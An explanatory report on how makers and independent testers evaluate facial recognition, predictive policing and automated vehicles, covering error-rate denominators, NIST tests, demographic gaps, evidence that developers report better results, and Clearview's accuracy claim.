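# Developer-run and independent testing of facial recognition, predictive policing and automated vehicles before public rollout

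## What are these systems, and what does testing them before rollout involve?

Facial recognition, predictive policing and automated driving affect people who never chose to use them. Police forces use facial recognition to pick out wanted people from camera images, and predictive policing software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit or suffer it. An automated driving system does all the driving in set conditions, such as within the mapped part of one city, whereas driver assistance needs a person to supervise it. Pedestrians cannot compare products or decline the service, so their protection depends largely on testing before rollout. Makers run many of the tests, and police forces, laboratories, regulators, academics and campaigners run others. The results often differ, sometimes only because the tests measured different things.

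### From data to a stop, a patrol or a crash

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces already on file, producing a similarity score for each comparison. Police use the software in two ways. In retrospective facial recognition (RFR), an officer uses a stored image of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, to search a database of known faces such as custody photographs. In live facial recognition (LFR), cameras film a street and the software compares every passing face with a watchlist of people the police want to find, triggering an alert when a score is high enough.

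After an alert, officers decide whether to stop the person. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, University of Essex academics Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six deployments by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. Officers in a control room compared the live picture with the watchlist picture and judged whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, they told colleagues on the street to stop the person and check their identity.

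The usual harm to someone LFR confuses with a suspect is being stopped by police. Cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson in London in February 2024, and he found the encounter "intimidating" and "aggressive", according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* covers a comparison of European trials by the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li. They point out that an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion in England and Wales, so the person need not answer questions. People may not know this when officers approach them.

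Errors in RFR can do more harm, because a match may steer a whole investigation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* names three Black men in the United States, Nijeer Parks, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, whom police falsely arrested in cases involving the technology. Detroit's police chief blamed the Williams arrest on "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" rather than the software. If he was right, testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

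Place-based predictive policing software uses the type, location and time of past crimes to estimate which small areas are likeliest to see more, and commanders then send patrols there. Person-based software scores individuals using records such as arrests, and police may visit or watch those with high scores. A bad forecast brings residents extra patrols, which lead to more stops and more penalties for minor offences that officers would not have noticed elsewhere. It also takes officers away from places that needed them. These mistakes are hard to detect because when a patrol finds no crime on a flagged block, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the offender off.

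An automated vehicle has cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software uses their signals to identify nearby objects and people and predict how they will move, then steers and brakes accordingly. No officer reviews the software's output before the vehicle acts on it, and an error can cause a crash that injures passengers, other drivers or pedestrians.

Although automated vehicles are not enforcement systems, their record offers an unusually good chance to check makers' claims against independent evidence. Companies have tested them on public roads for many years, and their worst errors leave traces. A crash causes damage and often leads to an insurance claim or a police report, so outsiders can count crashes without relying wholly on the maker. Crash rates per mile can also be compared with those of human drivers. A mistaken police stop that ends after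 a few minutes leaves much less evidence, and a needless patrol leaves almost none. The comparison with enforcement systems has limits, since crash statistics cannot measure an intrusion on privacy or a neighbourhood's loss of trust in the police.

### Who tests, and at what stage

The company or team that develops a system nearly always tests it first. A test is developer-run if the developer designs, carries out or controls it. Buyers test systems too. A police force may try a product on its own streets or pay a laboratory to examine it. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force commissioned studies of its software from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. Regulators can also run or order tests. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards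 agency, benchmarks face recognition algorithms that vendors choose to submit.

Reporters, academics and campaigners also test these systems uninvited, working from public records or from whatever they can observe. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, has calculated error rates for police live facial recognition from the forces' own figures. These testers have no client to please, but they usually have the least access.

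A third-party test is run by someone other than the maker or the buyer, regardless of who pays for it. For a test to be independent, the tester must also have no stake in the result and must control both the method and the publication. Real tests can be hard to classify. Fussey and Murray needed the Metropolitan Police's permission to enter its control rooms, and they sent the force a draft to check for factual errors. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the force had commissioned the study, but Fussey and Murray wrote that a research-council project funded it and that the findings were theirs alone. Their account is better evidence of who funded the study than a press summary.

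Testing usually starts with stored data and moves to real-world conditions. The first stage, called a technology evaluation, runs the software on stored images, video or records. It is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison of products because each one gets the same data. For a crime forecasting program, this might mean predicting last year's burglaries from those of the year before, and for a vehicle, replaying recorded drives through new software.

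A controlled field trial tests the equipment on real people or in real traffic, under conditions that the testers arrange. The US Department of Homeland Security ran one in 2022, in which 575 volunteers walked in small groups past several face recognition systems. The department traced about 97% of the errors to the cameras and their capture systems and only 3% to the matching algorithms, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Testing those algorithms alone on clean photographs would have missed nearly all of the errors. Field trials can still use too few volunteers. Yeung and Li found that a police trial in Nice had used just eight.

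An operational test covers the whole system, including its human operators, in the conditions where it will be used. In Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the London and South Wales police forces explained that they went beyond NIST's results because they already knew their algorithm performed well and wanted to understand how it did in operational environments.

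People in operational tests are seldom volunteers. In London, the police were testing the technology while also using it to look for suspects. Fussey and Murray noted that, under research ethics, a passer-by who avoids the cameras is exercising the right to decline to take part, but the same behaviour can look suspicious to a police officer. Fussey and Murray also found no clear research plan for judging whether LFR was useful to policing, as opposed to whether it worked technically. Yeung and Li called the word "trials" "seriously questionable" for these deployments because anyone who triggered an alert faced real consequences. The Metropolitan Police told Computer Weekly that its early operational testing "was limited", and that it had commissioned NPL for this reason.

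In-service monitoring means collecting and checking evidence about a system after rollout. For example, a police force may publish its false alerts each year, or a regulator may collect crash reports. Monitoring catches rare failures that a trial of ordinary length would miss, but by then the public is already bearing the risk.

How much testing must happen before rollout depends on the legal route to market. Under self-certification, which American carmakers use, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and no regulator approves it beforehand. Under type approval, the usual route for cars in Europe, an authority tests and approves a design before anyone may sell or use it. Either route can include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer normally writes the safety case, so it matters who is allowed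 to challenge it. For a driverless taxi, the developer might claim that the vehicle stops for pedestrians at night, cite supporting track tests and road data, and explain what remains uncertain.

### Two error rates and a threshold

Facial recognition can miss someone who is in the database or flag someone who is not, and testers measure these failures separately. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone. Both depend on the face-match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match.

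To see how the threshold works, suppose that 10 people on the watchlist and 1,000 people who are not on it walk past a camera.

| Threshold | Listed people flagged (of 10) | Other people flagged (of 1,000) | TPIR | FPIR | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 20 | 90% | 2% | 9 of 29 |
| 60 | 8 | 5 | 80% | 0.5% | 8 of 13 |
| 70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 6 of 7 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 prevents mistaken alerts for 19 people but misses three more wanted people. Every row shows the same software at a different threshold, so a maker who quotes the TPIR from the top row and the FPIR from the bottom row is combining two results that the software does not achieve together at any of these thresholds.

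Real software behaves the same way, though often with a milder trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a technology evaluation, used street footage from 2022 in which 401 people, either extras from acting agencies or police cadets, walked past police cameras about 4,000 times among the ordinary crowd. To measure TPIR, the laboratory ran the footage against a watchlist that held the walkers' photographs and some 180,000 custody images. To measure FPIR, it removed the walkers' photographs, so any alert for a walker had to be false.

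At a threshold of 45 the software found 93.8% of listed walkers and gave 48 false alerts, an FPIR of 1.20%. At 55 the figures were 89.3% and 0.17%, and at 63 they were 83.1% and no false alerts at all. (None in about 4,000 walks by 401 people does not prove that the true rate is zero.)

A longer watchlist also raises the FPIR, because each extra face is another chance of a false match. National Physical Laboratory researchers expected the FPIR at threshold 55 to fall to about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the list, and to 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. An FPIR is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the watchlist size.

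Testing cannot determine where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many mistaken stops one more arrest is worth. Essex Police asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who said that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7%, but that this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

### One trial, several error rates

The choice of denominator can greatly change a test's result, even when everyone agrees on what happened. The Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, and Fussey and Murray observed the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26, but four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and checked their identities,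 finding that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. The confirmed matches were therefore 19% of all alerts analysed, or 36% of the people stopped.

Eight of 42 is 19%, and press reports gave the remainder as an error rate. Verdict, for example, said the technology was "incorrect 81% of the time". Johanna Morley, the Metropolitan Police's senior technologist, instead put false alerts at 0.1% of faces scanned, or one in 1,000, DIGIT reported. The Home Office's *Fact Sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) likewise put false alerts in the London and South Wales trials at no more than 1 in 1,000 faces.

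Both figures can be true because one is a share of faces scanned and the other is a share of alerts. Suppose the cameras scanned 34,000 faces over the six deployments, a number chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and all 34 alerts without a confirmed match were false. Those 34 mistakes would be 0.1% of the faces scanned and 81% of the 42 alerts.

A shopper who is not on any list can use the per-face rate to judge how likely the cameras are to flag them. This rate is close to the FPIR because almost everyone who walks past is unlisted. The per-alert rate matters to an officer deciding how much to trust an alert, and to the person the officer is about to stop.

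The 81% overstates what the observers established. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers ruled out or the four who got away, so those 20 of the 42 alerts could in principle have been right. The true share of wrong alerts is between 14 of 42 (33%) and 34 of 42 (81%). It is probably nearer the top, because officers presumably had good reason to reject most of the 16. Because of these unchecked cases, Fussey and Murray avoided the term "false positive" and wrote only of verified matches. Their firmest figure is that the system misidentified 14 of the 22 people whom officers stopped, or 64%.

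That figure depends on the officers as well as the software, since a person had approved each of those 14 matches. Researchers who reviewed the South Wales trials counted errors differently, defining a false positive as an alert that the operator judges to be wrong. Applied to London, that definition gives 16 of 42, or 38%, but it leaves out all 14 mistaken stops, because the operator had judged those alerts to be right.

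People still disagree about whether to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned or by the number of alerts. Big Brother Watch objects that the per-face rate ignores how many alerts were correct and so makes the technology look more accurate than it is. By the group's account, cameras at Oxford Circus in February 2020 scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alerts were 0.08% of faces but 88% of alerts. The argument for the per-face rate is that it describes the system at a given setting, while the per-alert rate also depends on who walks past. In the invented example, eight of 13 alerts were correct at a threshold of 60. If one listed person had walked past instead of ten, the same software would have given five false alerts and at most one correct one.

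Error rates per face scanned and per alert can differ widely, as two facial recognition trials from 2026 show. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and had 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, which Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) gives as 0.00065% of faces or 3.08% of alerts. The police published the smaller figure, and Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026) reports that this match was the trial's only alert. The railway trial's error rate was therefore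 at most 0.0002% per face, lower than Western Australia's, but 100% per alert, although a single alert is too few to support a general rate.

Neither denominator includes wanted people whom the cameras missed. Yeung and Li stress that the live trials in London and Wales could not count these people, because when a suspect walks past without triggering an alert, nobody learns that the suspect was there. To measure misses, testers need people they already know are present, such as the walkers in the NPL footage. The Metropolitan Police did something similar in its early trials, monitoring the system's performance with a separate "blue" watchlist of officers, technical staff and others involved.

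## Do developers report better results than outsiders when they test their own work?

Developers and outsiders sometimes report different results only because they divide by different totals, but developers may also tend to get better results whatever the measure. Researchers using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, have found this tendency in most of the fields they have examined. Its size varies, and researchers disagree about its cause. Most of the evidence concerns crime-prevention programmes, psychological tests, medicines and teaching. This evidence is a good reason to want an independent check of a developer's figures, but an average across other products cannot show that a particular developer's result is wrong.

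### Crime programmes and violence-risk tools

In 2005, criminologists pooled 300 randomised field trials of programmes meant to reduce offending by individuals. Evaluators who had a lot of influence over how the programme ran, as its creators usually do, consistently reported substantially larger effects than other evaluators. The criminologists also found 12 earlier meta-analyses that had tested for this pattern, and in 11 of them the difference was in the same direction.

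Policing may be different. A later analysis pooled 42 studies of police strategies such as extra patrols at crime hot spots and crackdowns on street drug dealing. Evaluators who had helped to design the strategy or fix problems in its delivery did not report larger effects than those who had not. This is the comparison closest to predictive policing, but evaluators who help a force plan its patrols have less at stake than the founders of the predictive policing company PredPol, who owned the software they tested.

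Clinicians and prison staff use violence-risk tools to score how likely a patient or prisoner is to offend, much as person-based predictive policing scores people from their records. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, gathered 83 studies of nine common tools, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people. They counted a study as the designers' own if anyone who helped write the tool's English-language version also co-wrote the study. Only 12 of the 104 samples met that definition.

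The measure of accuracy was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A tool that predicts no better than chance scores 1. Designers' studies averaged 6.22, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.68 to 8.26. Independent studies averaged 3.08, with an interval of 2.45 to 3.88.

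The designers' odds ratio of 6.22 is twice the outsiders' 3.08, but the difference in the share of reoffenders flagged is much smaller. If a tool flagged half of the people who never reoffend, it would flag about 75% of those who do with an odds ratio of 3.08, and about 86% with 6.22.

| Studies compared | Designers' odds ratio (95% interval) | Independent odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
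| All | 6.22 (4.68–8.26) | 3.08 (2.45–3.88) |
| Tools with fixed scoring | 5.38 (3.82–7.58) | 2.56 (1.98–3.30) |
| Tools that guide a clinician's judgement | 8.60 (5.15–14.35) | 5.07 (3.27–7.84) |
| Journal articles | 6.13 (4.59–8.20) | 3.09 (2.39–3.98) |
| Theses, conference papers and government reports | 8.73 (2.06–36.94) | 3.07 (1.93–4.90) |
| All, counting translators as designers | 4.45 (3.06–6.47) | 3.04 (2.36–3.91) |

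Designers got better results in every row, but they contributed so few samples that the difference is statistically significant only for all studies together and for journal articles. Singh and colleagues concluded that the effect was specific to journals. That conclusion seems too strong, because at most two of the designers' samples came from anywhere else.

A bigger weakness is that the two groups did not test the same mix of tools. Two of the nine tools, one of them built to measure personality rather than risk, account for 32 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers' samples. Designers also more often tested the tools that guide a clinician's judgement, which scored higher in independent studies too. There were too few designers' studies to compare results tool by tool. The result also depends on the cut-off, as it does in face matching. The main analysis counted people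 at moderate risk as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted them as low risk instead, they found no clear authorship effect.

Earlier reviews of these tools had disagreed. Blair and colleagues found that tool authors reported a stronger correlation between scores and reoffending than outsiders did (0.37 against 0.28). Two other reviews found no difference, but designers of two of the tools wrote one, and tool designers supervised the other, a master's thesis. Singh and colleagues criticised both of these reviews on statistical grounds. Among the studies they collected themselves, 25 had a tool's designer or translator as a co-author, and none of the 25 disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

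### Drug trials and school programmes

Medicine has by far the most evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. "Sponsored" included studies that the company ran itself and those it only helped to pay for.

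Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. These risk ratios compare how often studies reached a result, not how large the effects were. Lundh and colleagues could not pool effect sizes because the papers reported them too differently. The risk ratio for harms was 1.37, but its interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether the two groups differed.

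*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials with mixed funding. That is a risk ratio of only about 1.15, but an odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4). The two measures are easy to confuse, and the odds ratio usually sounds more dramatic. The mixed-funding trials also had some industry money, so the study does not compare makers with outsiders.

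The drug figures could reflect either more flattering tests by companies or better drugs. Comparing studies of the same product avoids this problem. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same teaching programmes, using the What Works Clearinghouse, an American database of education research. Studies that the developer had run or paid for found average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. The quality of the programme cannot explain that gap, although differences in how well it was taught might.

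### Biased testing or better delivery?

Criminologists have debated two explanations for these results. The "cynical view" is that developers' interests bias the design, analysis or reporting of their trials. The "high fidelity view" is that developers get better results because they make sure staff carry out the programme properly. In 2009 the criminologist Eisner argued that the evidence could not rule out the cynical view. He listed four programmes for which the developers' trials had found benefits and independent trials had not, but accepted that many other programmes had passed independent tests. He proposed that reviewers check studies for signs of bias, such as convenient definitions of the outcome and selective reporting.

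One way developers could bias their results is by leaving disappointing ones unpublished. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that education developers do this more than independent researchers, whose funders usually expect a report whatever the result. Developers could also choose a favourable test. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) includes a review by Cheung and Slavin of 645 education studies. Effects were about twice as large when the experimenters had made the test themselves as when they used an independent one.

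Standard quality checks can miss choices like these. In the Cochrane review, sponsored drug studies were no worse than others on most standard measures of bias, and they did better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). A company can randomise and blind a trial correctly and still compare its drug with a weak rival. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results (risk ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.98), so some of the slant came from how researchers wrote up their findings.

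In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Wolf said fraud was not the general explanation for developers' better results: "Developers are proud of their products. They believe in them."

Better delivery is a serious alternative explanation for developers' better results. In reviews of programmes to prevent drug use, violence and similar problems, well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly delivered ones, a difference big enough to account for the whole gap that Wolf and colleagues measured. Of Eisner's four cases, one supports this explanation and another counts against it. Project ALERT, a drug-prevention course for American pupils, had no effect in its independent trial, but a later analysis by the same outside team found benefits in groups with more conscientious and sociable leaders. Independent evaluators found that Reconnecting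 Youth, a programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the design more closely, so poor delivery cannot explain the result.

For the violence-risk tools, Singh and colleagues found no sign that staff training or agreement between raters accounted for the authorship effect. This is weak evidence against the delivery explanation, because studies reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples. Singh and colleagues also suggested that designers may test a tool on people similar to those they used to build it. That could be proper use of the tool if buyers plan to use it in similar settings, but otherwise it could make the tool look more accurate than it would be for them.

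Some of Eisner's critics objected that he had looked for bias only among developers. In *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, Sherman and Strang (2009) argued that outsiders can have motives too: a failed programme may bring an evaluator more attention than a successful one, and an evaluator who depends on a government department for the next contract may feel pressure to report success. They also described a well-known police experiment in Kansas City whose independent evaluators reported that extra patrols had no effect on crime. The experiment covered only 15 patrol beats, too few to detect an effect on particular crimes. A later trial at 110 hot spots found that extra patrols did have an effect.

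Sherman and Strang offered their own work as a counterexample. They had helped to develop trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet to discuss the harm they caused, often with the victim. In four trials in Canberra that they analysed themselves, the conferences made no difference to reconvictions on average (effect size 0.00, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.16). In eight trials that outsiders analysed, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, offenders who attended conferences had fewer reconvictions (effect size −0.19, 95% interval −0.29 to −0.09). The effect size here is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

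The example shows that developers do not always report the better result, but the comparison is imperfect because police leadership changed repeatedly in Canberra and was steadier elsewhere, and the offenders differed. The British result was also not wholly independent. After seeing a draft of the evaluation, Sherman suggested counting how often people were reconvicted instead of only whether they were, and the evaluator added an analysis that showed a statistically significant fall of 27%. That may well have been the better measure, but a developer suggested it, and a reviewer who sorted studies by their authors' names would have missed his involvement.

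### What would separate the explanations

A developer and an outsider could analyse the same data without seeing each other's work, to separate biased analysis from better delivery of the trial. Any difference in their results could not come from delivery, because they would be studying the same people and events. To test whether delivery matters, researchers would need to record how closely staff followed the design in both kinds of trial, then compare trials with similar delivery. A public register listing every trial before it starts would show which ones developers never publish. The best option would be to assign evaluators to products at random. Researchers have run a similar experiment on how auditors are paid, but not on tests of policing software.

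Better delivery is a less likely explanation for developers' better results in some tests of automated systems than in others. In a technology evaluation, a face recognition algorithm runs on stored photographs and should give the same scores whoever runs it, provided the version and settings are the same. If the maker gets better results than an outsider on the same images, someone has changed the settings or the scoring. In an operational test, the maker's engineers may place the cameras better or train the officers longer, so the better result may be real.

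A police force that will run the system without the maker's engineers should still expect a result closer to the outsider's, and so should the people its cameras scan. It makes little difference to them whether the maker's figure was biased or came from running the system unusually well. The cause matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the problem, because bias calls for a different tester, while a poorly run system calls for better training.

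### No equivalent measurement for AI systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the average gap between developers' and outsiders' results for AI systems. The gap is hard to measure partly because two parties seldom report results for the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) catalogued about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test). Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, the differences between their results exceeded a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences may come from different test settings, and they do not by themselves show that developers reported higher scores.

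Outside checks are also uncommon in developers' own publications. Of 40 technical reports on language models that anyone can download, only eight included a third-party evaluation, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026). Data for comparing developers' results with independent ones do exist. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) used 5,371 developer-reported scores alongside results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, but they did so to rank the models. Measuring whether developers report better results would require pairing developer and independent scores for the same version of each model on the same test, with the same settings.

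## How do makers' claims for facial recognition compare with independent laboratory tests?

Developers' claims are easier to check for facial recognition than for most AI products, because NIST tests hundreds of algorithms on the same photographs. Its results confirm that the best software is very accurate on good photographs. However, some makers advertised claims without adequate tests to support them, and others quoted results for an easier task than the one police use the software for.

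### How NIST runs its tests

Makers can send NIST a working program, which NIST tests for free. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), calls this a "black box" test on "sequestered" data. NIST does not see how the program works, which protects the maker's trade secrets. The maker does not see the test photographs, which come from government files such as police mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. NIST runs every program on the same images and publishes the error rates.

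NIST's test is independent because NIST controls the method and the publication and has no stake in who wins. Makers still decide whether to enter and which version to submit. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that some entries were prototypes that customers could not necessarily buy.

NIST tests facial recognition software on two tasks. In one-to-one matching, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as when a traveller's face is checked against a passport. NIST runs the software on many such pairs. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold for a match, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it.

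Live and retrospective facial recognition both use one-to-many matching, in which the software searches a whole database for one face. NIST usually publishes the miss rate, which is 100% minus the true positive identification rate (TPIR).

One-to-many searches can run with or without a threshold. Without one, in what NIST calls investigation, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, for a person to review. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%, since even a search for someone who is not in the database returns strangers' faces. NIST therefore counts how often the right person fails to come first. With a threshold, which NIST calls identification, the software returns only high-scoring faces. NIST sets each program's threshold to give the same FPIR, then compares how often the programs miss people who are in the database.

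### How accurate the software is now

NIST's *clearviewai_002* is a report card for an algorithm submitted in June 2024 by Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police. It compares the algorithm's miss rates with the lowest that NIST had measured, which all came from one algorithm by the developer QazSmartVision. The database held 1.6 million people, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly returned a match, was 0.3%.

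| Photographs | Investigation: lowest miss rate | Investigation: Clearview (rank) | Identification: lowest miss rate | Identification: Clearview (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots from the front | 0.04% | 0.08% (66th of 547) | 0.05% | 0.23% (84th of 547) |
| Mugshots and webcam images | 0.51% | 0.74% (66th of 509) | 0.57% | 1.70% (72nd of 507) |
| Mugshots and profile views | 3.90% | 4.42% (20th of 478) | 4.60% | 12.87% (40th of 477) |
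| Visa and border photographs | 0.08% | 0.12% (20th of 429) | 0.13% | 0.64% (59th of 428) |
| Visa and kiosk photographs | 3.43% | 4.91% (58th of 380) | 4.43% | 6.61% (31st of 380) |

The best software misses about one person in 2,000 with a good frontal photograph and about one in 22 with a profile view. The leading software may have improved since NIST issued the card. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French maker, announced that it had come first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests.

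Algorithms ranked well below the top also perform strongly in one-to-one tests. In early 2026, a new algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th among more than 350 in its best category, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It failed to match 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million.

Because NIST repeats the same kinds of test, its results also show progress. ID Tech Wire reported that in an earlier round with 75 systems, the leading system had a miss rate of 0.16% for identification among 1.6 million mugshots, about three times the 0.05% in the table. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. A police force still running an old version does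 not get these gains, and Grother lists the use of "legacy" algorithms as a risk.

### Why a one-to-one result says little about a search

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a search gives the software many chances to make that mistake. Let *f* be the false match rate for one comparison and *N* the number of people in the database. If the person in the search photograph is not among them, each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. The search is correct only if all *N* comparisons do so, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)^*N* when the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

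FPIR = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *N* × *f* is much smaller than 1, this is roughly *N* × *f*. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with *f* at one in a million. About one innocent visitor in 2,000 will match someone on the list, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day can expect five false matches daily. Larger databases produce far more:

| People in the database | Searches with a false match, if *f* is one in a million |
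|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,600,000 | 79.8% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Under this formula, holding the FPIR to 0.3% with 1.6 million people enrolled would require a false match rate of about one in 530 million. An operator can get closer to that by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more people. Police buyers most need to know how many people the software still finds once the threshold is high enough for a database the size of theirs, and a maker who advertises a one-to-one accuracy of "over 99%" has left that out.

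Some search programs do more than run *N* separate comparisons and sort the scores, and Grother notes that the FPIR of some stays roughly constant as the database grows. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states that the formula "does not apply" to these products and that they need a separate one-to-many test. A one-to-one result could therefore make a search product look better or worse than it is.

### Differences between groups of people

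In 2019 Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Miss rates usually differed less than threefold between demographic groups, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. On high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between groups.

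Misses and false positives have different causes. A camera that underexposes dark skin can cause misses, which better lighting can prevent. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, because the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from some groups. NIST suggests that makers may have trained it on too few faces from those groups. Since a system normally applies one score threshold to everyone, a threshold strict enough for one group can allow too many false positives in another.

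Some products still have large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) highlights one result in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women, and another in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The make-up of the database affects these ratios. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of matching someone from her own group. That could explain a threefold gap, but only a small part of a 200-fold one.

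Grother gives a one-to-one example that avoids this complication. At a single threshold, a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

In a search, the effect of these gaps also depends on whose photographs are in the database. Suppose, as Grother does, that a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If false matches occur only within groups, a thousand searches for people from each group who aren't in the database would produce about 200 false positives in the first group and eight in the second. The first group makes up a fifth of the database but accounts for 96% of the false positives. The gap a police force sees in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than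 the published one, depending on its custody records.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known audit of bias in face software, but it tested programs that guess whether a face is male or female, not programs that recognize individuals. The three companies' programs it tested had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit a year later, those companies' new versions made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, and two companies that the first audit had left out did worse than them. Publicity probably spurred the improvement, but the follow-up could not prove it, because nobody had measured the two other companies' programs a year earlier.

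Grother and colleagues objected that people widely cited this kind of research as evidence about face recognition, which it had not tested. Guessing someone's sex from one picture and deciding whether two pictures show the same person are separate tasks, and a product can do well at one and badly at the other. Their own tests did find large gaps in face recognition, so their objection does not mean it is free of bias.

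### Clearview's "100% accurate"

In October 2019 Clearview was circulating *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019), which had the words "Conducted Independently" on its cover. A panel made up of a former chief judge of New York, an AI researcher and an urban policy analyst had searched Clearview's 2.8 billion images for 834 American legislators. They checked the top two results for each and found no mistakes, so they rated the software "100% accurate" across all racial and demographic groups. BuzzFeed News found the report in Clearview's sales pitch to the police in North Miami. The report does not identify who chose or paid the panel. A critic quoted by the AI Incident Database said that none of the three seemed to have any experience with face recognition.

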